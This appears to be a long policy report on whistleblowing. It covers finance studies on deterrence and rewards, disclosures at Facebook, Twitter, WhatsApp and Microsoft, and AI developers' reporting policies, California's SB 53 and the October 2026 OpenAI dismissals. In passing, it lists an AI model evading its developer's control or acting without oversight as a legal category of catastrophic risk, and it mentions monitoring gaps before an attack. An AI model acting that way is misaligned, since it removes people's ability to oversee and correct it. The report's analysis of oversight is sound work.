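Managers have reasons to fear exposure. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% in the five days around a public allegation, and by 7.3% if it concerned manipulated earnings, according to *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences*. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that cases with a whistleblower had higher fines and longer prison sentences, and that regulators started proceedings sooner. Whistleblowers may have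 caused this by supplying better evidence, but they may also be more likely to report the worst frauds.

*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examined how leaks of bank customer records affected tax haven users who had not yet been caught. After the first leak, customers suddenly moved deposits out of tax havens, and banks known to help tax evaders lost market value. The banks most involved lost the most and those with no known ties to evasion lost nothing, so a general fall in bank shares is unlikely to explain the losses. Later leaks had smaller effects, and a customer who moves money out of a tax haven doesn't necessarily start paying tax on it.

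### Paying whistleblowers

If fear of exposure deters misconduct, larger rewards for whistleblowers should deter more of it by bringing out more information. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether larger rewards do bring out more information, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During those years, appeals courts in some parts of the country issued decisions that increased the rewards whistleblowers could expect, while the rules elsewhere stayed the same.

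Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9% more suits than expected from the comparison. The government investigated for 36.5% longer, and the share of suits that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. This suggests that the extra suits were not mostly attempts to get rich from weak claims, which the government should have dropped quickly. Dey and colleagues also found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem with their employer. Such a fall was one of the critics' main fears.

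More lawsuits don't prove that companies commit less fraud, and Dey and colleagues do not claim to weigh all the costs and benefits. Their sample excludes every complaint that a company settled internally, so it makes employers look worse than they are. In the whistleblowers' accounts, companies usually ignored the problem. They tried to cover it up in 10% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. Only 21% of the accounts described no retaliation. Whistleblowers earned an estimated 7% to 9% less than similar colleagues in later years, based on neighbourhood incomes, though the expected reward of about $140,000 seems to have covered the loss.

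Berger and Lee tested deterrence more directly in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Nearly all listed companies came under the programme at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some already faced a similar risk from whistleblowers, because their shareholders included pension funds from states whose false claims laws covered financial fraud. The SEC's programme changed much less for these companies than for the rest.

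The estimated probability of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the newly exposed companies, relative to companies that already faced the risk. *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023) also found that fraud became significantly less likely after the programme began.

Berger and Lee used a score that estimates the chance of manipulation from a company's accounts, rather than a count of frauds, so managers who learned to cheat in ways the score misses would look honest. Even if the result is accurate, the effect is moderate. Berger and Lee cite a rough estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17% reduction, the middle of their range, would lower that to about 9.3%.

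### Why a count of reports can mislead

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms, obtained from a provider of internal reporting systems. Firms with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and these cost them less. In an earlier version of the study, a one standard deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

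Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems before they reach court. Well-run companies may also both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. But it gives a good reason not to treat a large number of reports as a sign of bad conduct.

Counts of reported breaches can be a misleading measure of compliance because they also depend on the share of breaches that employees report. In a hypothetical example, Company A breaks its privacy rules 10 times in a year and employees report half of the breaches, while Company B breaks its rules 20 times and employees report a tenth. A has 5 reports and B has 2, so B appears more compliant despite committing twice as many breaches. If B then persuades its staff to report half of all breaches and reduces the breaches to 14 a year, its reports rise from 2 to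 7 even though its breaches fall by 30%.

An outside auditor could partly solve this by looking for breaches independently. Suppose the auditor finds 10 breaches at B in the first year, and only one is in the log. That suggests employees report about a tenth of breaches, so the 2 reports imply about 20 breaches. This estimate would be too low if the auditor and the employees both noticed mainly the obvious breaches.

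Many leadership teams nevertheless had a "goal" of zero reports, compliance officers told the researchers, according to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the system exists. Reports also need to lead to action, as the title of *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) suggests.

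### Frances Haugen and Meta's $17 billion settlement

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September. Some of the documents described XCheck, a programme that shielded millions of prominent users from some of Facebook's normal enforcement. Facebook had said that its rules applied to everyone, but an internal review had concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

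Facebook replied that XCheck gave difficult decisions a second look, and that it had already identified the problems and was fixing them. Its Oversight Board, which Facebook created and funds to review its content decisions, then examined the programme. In 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations, at least in part. The disclosure showed that Facebook's practice differed from its promise, and it led to specific changes. But the board is not a regulator, and Meta chose which recommendations to accept.

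Other documents contained research on teenagers, including a finding that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls who had them. Facebook said the newspaper had misrepresented the research and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful. Less than two weeks after the article, Facebook paused plans for a children's version of Instagram. Zuckerberg rejected the broader charge that the company put profit ahead of safety, and Facebook pointed out that Haugen had not worked on some of the subjects she discussed.

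State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and a group of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children and hiding the harm. In August 2026, during the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Under the proposed terms, Meta would set hard daily limits on children's use, stop notifications during school hours and strengthen age checks. Before the settlement, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had defended the company's child safety record in court.

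Insider evidence contributed to this case, though it's hard to say how much. The states' investigation followed the newspaper articles, according to Ortutay, so the disclosures probably helped to start the case. Just before the trial, the judge refused Meta's request to bar a whistleblower from testifying for the states, calling it an attempt "to eliminate a strong witness", Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reported. But the states' power to make Meta hand over documents also helped them reach a deal, and Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* gives much of the credit to lawyers who changed their strategy during the trial.

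Meta settled almost five years after the first articles appeared. A 13-year-old who was using Instagram then would have been an adult, or nearly one, when Meta settled.

### Security chiefs at Twitter and WhatsApp

Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, ran security at Twitter from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he told the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice that Twitter had never complied with its 2011 consent order. He alleged that about half the staff had access to sensitive live systems and that Twitter could not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his account inaccurate and opportunistic.

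Zatko testified to the Senate in September 2022, a month before Elon Musk took over Twitter, so nobody can now separate any response by Twitter to Zatko from the effects of the takeover. The FTC questioned Twitter's former security staff but has not published a finding on whether Zatko's main charges were true.

Attaullah Baig made similar claims about WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in a lawsuit filed in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' personal data without leaving a trace and that attackers took over as many as 500,000 accounts a day (Frank on Fraud, *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily*, 2025). He said Meta dismissed him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the SEC (Bloomberg Government, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, 2025).

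Meta said it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that his claims distorted its security team's work. It added that he had been a more junior manager than he suggested, and that the Department of Labor had rejected his retaliation complaint.

A federal judge dismissed Baig's suit in March 2026 but allowed him to try again. Baig believed he was reporting possible violations of an FTC order, according to Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026). But he had sued under a law that protects people who report securities violations and certain kinds of fraud, and the judge found that his security reports did not concern the company's accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. In the autumn, Meta asked her to permanently dismiss the fourth version of his complaint, arguing that he still had not shown that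 the managers he blamed knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

The rulings so far concern Baig's legal protection, not WhatsApp's security, and none decides whether 1,500 engineers had the access he described. There is no public sign that his disclosure changed how the company handles data.

Anonymous accusations can be even harder to test. Another lawsuit, citing unnamed whistleblowers, alleged that Meta can read WhatsApp messages despite promising that encryption prevents it. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 because the plaintiffs gave too little detail about how the whistleblowers knew this, but did not call it frivolous, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Meta replied that they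 still had not plausibly shown any such access, according to MLex's *Meta says US WhatsApp privacy suit still fails to show access* (2026).

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A leak at Microsoft led to a much faster change. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

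Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking those terms or using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August article, it hired a law firm for a new review. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had withdrawn some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

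The leak almost certainly caused the withdrawal, since Microsoft credited the reporting and acted within 50 days. Smith said the company had promised its customers privacy and so had not looked at this customer's data, and that The Guardian's sources knew things Microsoft could not learn. Microsoft could still check the story against its own records of storage use and AI services. Baig's and Zatko's charges were broader, and their employers rejected them.

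The decision also cost Microsoft relatively little, since it withdrew services from one unit and kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military. The leak made Microsoft enforce its rule, but probably did not end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the August article, and an Israeli official said the withdrawal would not harm the military's operations.

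### Whether disclosure makes companies write less down

Facebook's response to Haugen gives some support to executives' fear that leaks make a company less open with its own staff. In October 2021 The New York Times reported that Facebook was closing some internal discussion groups on safety and elections to employees who did not work on those subjects. Facebook said that leaks damaged the effectiveness and morale of the teams involved. Haugen could collect documents about subjects outside her job because so many employees could read them. The new limits made another such leak harder, but they also made engineers on other teams less likely to notice problems.

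Researchers at Meta described more direct pressure on what they wrote. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about research on children's use of virtual reality. According to The Washington Post, the documents showed that soon after Haugen's disclosures, Meta had suggested researchers make sensitive work less risky by involving lawyers, which might keep their communications out of court, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Meta said the employees had picked out a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

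Lawyers' involvement later became an issue in the states' trial. In August 2026 the states asked the judge to make Meta review all its claims that documents were confidential legal communications, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. They argued that Meta could not have applied the wrong legal standard to only one document. The accusation came from Meta's opponents, but it shows how hard it can be to tell honest legal advice from an attempt to hide research.

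The executives are partly right that whistleblowing leads companies to avoid written records, but fear of lawsuits does too. In 2008, long before anyone leaked its records, Google was worried about antitrust investigations and lawsuits. It told employees to be careful about what they wrote and set its internal chats to delete automatically by default. In 2023 a federal judge found that it had failed to preserve chats it should have kept for a lawsuit. Google replied that it took its duties seriously and had handed over millions of documents.

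AI developers also restrict access for security reasons. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited how many employees could see its most sensitive projects because it was concerned about foreign spying. The White House commitments include protecting model weights against insiders, so some of this secrecy helps keep a safety promise and would continue even if nobody went to the press.

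Rules that require companies to keep records can limit the damage that leaks do to record-keeping. The FTC's 2019 order, for example, requires Facebook to document its decisions on each privacy review. Such rules cannot make reviewers write frankly, however, and there seems to be no study of how much companies' records deteriorate after a leak.

### What carries over from finance to AI

The finding that best transfers to AI companies is that employees easily learn things that outsiders can discover only with great effort. This should be at least as true in a company that tests its strongest models internally before outsiders know they exist. Disclosure has already corrected the record in AI. For example, Microsoft admitted to the unapproved GPT-4 tests in India only after a former OpenAI researcher had described them to the press.

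Deterrence carries over less well, because it works best on managers who know they are breaking a rule. An executive who hides a hack from the FTC has good reason to fear a whistleblower, but a company that can't trace where its phone numbers came from may not know it is breaking its promise. Berger and Lee suggest that worried managers also search for violations they don't yet know about. Such searches could help with neglect, but they would help less with a weakness that the company doesn't have the technology to fix.

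Rewards depend even more on the law, because the SEC and the False Claims Act pay whistleblowers from money the government recovers. If a developer breaks a voluntary safety framework, there is usually no penalty to share, unless the company also misled investors or broke another law. Lawmakers would have to penalise such breaches, or fund rewards another way, before they could copy the programmes that worked in finance.

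It would also be hard to tell whether such a scheme worked. Wilde had 317 accused companies to study, but only a handful of developers build frontier models, so a 17% fall in broken promises could not be detected statistically. Investigators can check suspicious accounts against invoices and bank records. They could check some AI allegations in a similar way, such as a claim that a company skipped a required test or did not deliver the computing power it had pledged. But a claim that a model is too dangerous to release is much harder to check, because honest experts may disagree.

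Finally, even successful disclosures may come too late. Microsoft took 50 days to act on a specific leak that it could check against its own records, and the states took almost five years to reach a settlement with Meta. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release 25 days after its first warning about the model. An employee who disagreed with that judgement would have needed an outside body that could understand the evidence and act on it within about three weeks.

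## What deters and what protects employees who report

An OpenAI employee who wanted to challenge the company's judgement on Astra would also have had personal risks to consider. They would have signed a confidentiality agreement, and might have held shares worth more than several years' salary or needed the job to stay in the country. Whether the law protected them would have depended on whom they told and often on whether the danger they saw was also illegal.

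### What an employee stands to lose

Almost everyone who works for a technology company promises to keep its secrets. US law makes some exceptions to that promise. The SEC forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Neither exception covers a conversation with a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

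This matters more in AI than in most industries because the evidence of a danger is often a trade secret. An employee who thinks a new training method makes a model harder to monitor can't say much about the problem without describing the method. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's implications for national security.

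Pay in shares is a second deterrent. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid much of their staff's compensation this way. Employees can usually sell shares in a private company only when the company arranges a sale, so it keeps some power over wealth they have already earned, even after they leave.

Some employees have much less time because of their immigration status. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled professionals, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Retaliation suits usually take far longer, so a worker could win in court after already having had to leave the United States.

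The law itself can deter employees from reporting when it protects only reports of illegal conduct. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or to someone in the company with authority over the problem. It does not protect employees who report dangers that break no law, and few laws forbid companies from training dangerous models.

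Laws for other industries go further. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that federal law, for example, protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith. They also warned California against protecting reports of dangers that break no law only when the company had broken its own policy. Such a rule would penalize companies for writing strong policies, since each added promise would give employees another protected reason to report the company.

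Employees who report internally, as their company asks, may lose protection by doing so. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is dismissed after reporting securities fraud only to a manager can't use that law, though other laws may help.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

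OpenAI combined several of these deterrents in the papers it gave to departing employees. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, days after the leaders of the superalignment team resigned. To keep their vested (already earned) shares, former employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. William Saunders, a former member of the team, later told a Senate committee that people who refused to sign would lose all their shares, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

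Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the Bing tests in India, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. Dey and colleagues estimated the expected reward for whistleblowers under the False Claims Act at about a twelfth of that, which wouldn't persuade many people to make the same sacrifice.

The day after Vox's article, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel shares. It also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from the sales where they might cash out their shares. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause, but he was responsible for it either way.

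Within a week of the first article, OpenAI apologised, removed the terms and told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides. That is one of the quickest corrections on record after a disclosure. OpenAI also gave up little by making it, if it had really never cancelled anyone's shares. But a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and the secrecy clause made it hard for employees to find out whether anyone had defied the ban.

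The reversal dealt with public criticism, but in July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC about OpenAI's other agreements. They alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

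Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August that he feared the agreements were stifling disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have published a finding on the complaint, so its claims remain allegations. If the whistleblowers described the terms accurately, the company could face a penalty even if it never enforced them. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering firm KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had silenced.

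OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree to one. It acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could still affect some public disclosures, but said they exempt internal reports and reports to regulators.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies promise

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table draws on both versions of OpenAI's policy (OpenAI (2024) and OpenAI (2026)) and, for Anthropic, on *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

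| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Officers, employees and extended workers | The same groups, plus interns, agents and anyone else providing services; in the EU, also former employees, job applicants and others | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| What staff may report | Violations of law or company policy; objections to business decisions go to the team in charge | The same violations, plus any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; other, unpublished policies cover the rest |
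| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline; staff may not try to identify the reporter | Anonymous hotline; OpenAI says it cannot access identifying metadata | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside provider |
| Who investigates | Unnamed "dedicated functions"; some cases go to the board's audit committee | For safety concerns, the compliance team with subject experts, who may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |
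| Outside disclosure | No ban on reporting to government agencies | Staff may report to agencies and Congress without telling OpenAI first | Broad protection when internal channels fail, according to Anthropic's answer to a 2025 survey |

The most important change in OpenAI's policy is the new category for safety concerns. Under the 2024 policy, if an employee thought a launch was dangerous, though it broke no rule, the complaint would be treated as one about a business decision and go to the people responsible for that decision. The 2026 policy explicitly covers concerns about weak safeguards, gaps in testing, new risks from a model's capabilities and failures to comply with the Preparedness Framework.

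OpenAI's response to such a concern is more limited. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. Suppose a researcher reports that a model needs another month of testing. If the right executives have seen the evidence and still want to launch, the review can end without resolving the researcher's objection.

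OpenAI's policy also sets response times for misconduct reports but not for safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team promises only to say when its review has ended. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so the same missed test could get a full investigation or an informal review, depending on whether somebody meant to skip it.

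OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. OpenAI dropped that ban in the 2026 revision and instead promises that it can't access the metadata and will respect requests for anonymity. But a detailed report on an unusual experiment may identify its writer without any metadata, because only three people might know about the experiment, and the old ban at least addressed that danger.

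Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who investigates reports, may not be independent. In December 2025 the role was held by Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. He probably understands the policy better than almost anyone, which should help him recognise a breach. But an employee may be reporting a decision that Kaplan took part in, and the alternative recipient is another top executive.

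The narrow scope of Anthropic's reporting policy also illustrates Bullock and Arnold's warning. Employees can use its channel to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months after publishing the reporting policy, Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Continuing to train a model without the safeguards the pledge required may no longer be a breach, so removing the pledge also reduced what the channel covers.

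### Scores, a campaign and actual use

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. It argues that outsiders and prospective employees can't judge a policy they haven't read. The Information reported that one company, which AIWI did not name, objected and sent the organisation a cease-and-desist letter.

The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy and how good the policy is. In late 2025 it found that only one of eight companies, OpenAI, had a public policy. Google had said in the institute's survey that its policy was public, citing its code of conduct. The institute disagreed because the code describes reporting channels but Google keeps the detailed policies internal.

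The survey answers also deserve some caution because companies graded themselves. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most favourable answer on independence, saying that their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. OpenAI also said that its policy gave "full" protection to disclosures made to outsiders, including journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels failed, but in its note on that answer it mentioned only government agencies.

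In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, some significantly and others only partially, and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before AIWI sent its criticism, so the changes can't all be credited to the campaign. AIWI still couldn't tell how independent the compliance team was of executives, or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. US companies can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and employment contracts often preserve that right.

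A published policy doesn't show that anyone uses it or that it works. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the outcomes and the rate of retaliation. A high share of anonymous reports might mean that staff trust the hotline, or that they are afraid to give their names. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed, which is a start, but that is not the same as publishing the results.

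AIWI also cites a figure that may discourage people from reporting internally: 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved someone who had first reported inside the company. Whether this shows that internal reporting is riskier depends on how many whistleblowers start that way. If 95% of all whistleblowers do, they face no extra risk. If 75% do, as among people who received SEC awards, their rate of retaliation would be about six times that of people who go straight to the authorities (95/75 divided by 5/25). The sixfold figure is only an illustration, because the two percentages describe different groups. Still, internal reporting is plausibly riskier, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about.

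### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives employees two routes to protection. The wider one builds on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 turned some AI safety promises into legal duties, such as following the developer's published framework, so any employee of a developer can now report a breach of those duties as a violation of law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this route also covers reports of materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and of failures to report serious incidents.

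In February 2026, there was a dispute over whether OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. An employee who reasonably believed the critics were right could have told California's attorney general and been protected, even if the model was never going to hurt anyone. The test is "reasonable cause to believe", so the employee would not have needed to be certain or correct.

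The second route protects reports of danger that breaks no law, but fewer people can use it. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court could read that phrase as covering most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, that means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model does one of the following:

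- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. An engineer who feared David Robinson's scenario, in which AI agents lock up hospitals' computers, could qualify if the agents acted on their own and the expected harm was large enough, but not if criminals directed them, however many hospitals were at risk. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might also fall outside the definition.

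The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack show how hard the threshold is to apply. Emailing executives counts as using a protected channel, and nobody has reported that OpenAI punished them. But if it had, they might have struggled to show that a gap in monitoring, months before any attack, pointed to a specific danger of that size. They would have had a stronger case if the gap also broke a published commitment.

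Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous channel for these reports, update the person who made the report every month and inform the board each quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise these updates, though the company may still provide them. The policy appears to let all staff use the channel, which the law does not require. Anyone acting in good faith can use the channel, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore make a legitimate anonymous report, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the law.

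An employee who suffers retaliation can seek damages, a court order and attorneys' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The burden of proof may matter more, because once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. California's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in that much in about ten minutes, so a lawsuit is a much greater threat.

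### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, advisers and board members, but amendments in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the vote, removed them and restricted which dangers could be reported. A California State Assembly analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name who had taken part.

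Excluding contractors is the most serious loss, because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models in search of weaknesses, and these people may find a dangerous ability before any employee does. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation either.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. These concerns are reasonable for disclosures to the press but weaker here, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* protects disclosures only to the government and inside the company, and exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

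Some criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The law's second route covers dangers that haven't yet caused harm, and the first covers a broken safety rule whether or not anyone gets hurt, yet the Public Press's comparison of whistleblower laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law lacks a proper set of remedies, but SB 53 provides for court orders and attorneys' fees and builds on the existing Labor Code. The critics are right that the threshold for lawful dangers is unusually high. New York relies on an older state law that protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without a minimum of 50 victims.

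### Europe and Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and those who help someone report. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026, and the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting them in November 2025.

Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect a person who goes to the press. According to the EU appendix of OpenAI's policy, this may apply if earlier reports didn't lead to proper action in time, if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but neglecting a serious danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most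 capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher employed in San Francisco generally can't rely on these protections just because the company also sells its models in Europe.

In the United States, Grassley and other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would therefore cover most reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, without California's threshold of 50 victims. Congress had not passed it by January 2026, according to AIWI. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly supported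 SB 53.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The most public test of these protections has been OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical point of contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had invited to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

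OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals. When the researchers objected publicly, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

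The researchers told their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each gives a different account of the events behind the dismissal:

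- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "Talking to METR was my job", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. He says he kept his managers informed, believed senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
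- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

According to a later report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so it doesn't show that anyone passed on secrets. But it may also have deleted messages that could have cleared the researchers. Constantin reported that all three deny passing any company secrets to outsiders.

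The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the dismissed employees mishandled, which rules it applied, or whether METR or Greenblatt received anything they should not have. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman these questions in a letter on 29 October. No court or regulator has published a ruling on the dismissals.

Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, so they could have broken a rule that was new or unclear to them. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more harshly against people whose work was inconvenient. OpenAI has not published the most useful evidence, which would be how it treated other employees who mishandled similar information but had not worked with outside evaluators or argued for limits on new models.

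### Which protections would have applied

If California law governed their contracts, all three researchers probably counted as employees responsible for managing serious risks under SB 53. The law would then have protected them if they had reported a qualifying danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over them at OpenAI. It would not have protected them for discussing the same danger with METR or Redwood Research, which fall into none of these categories.

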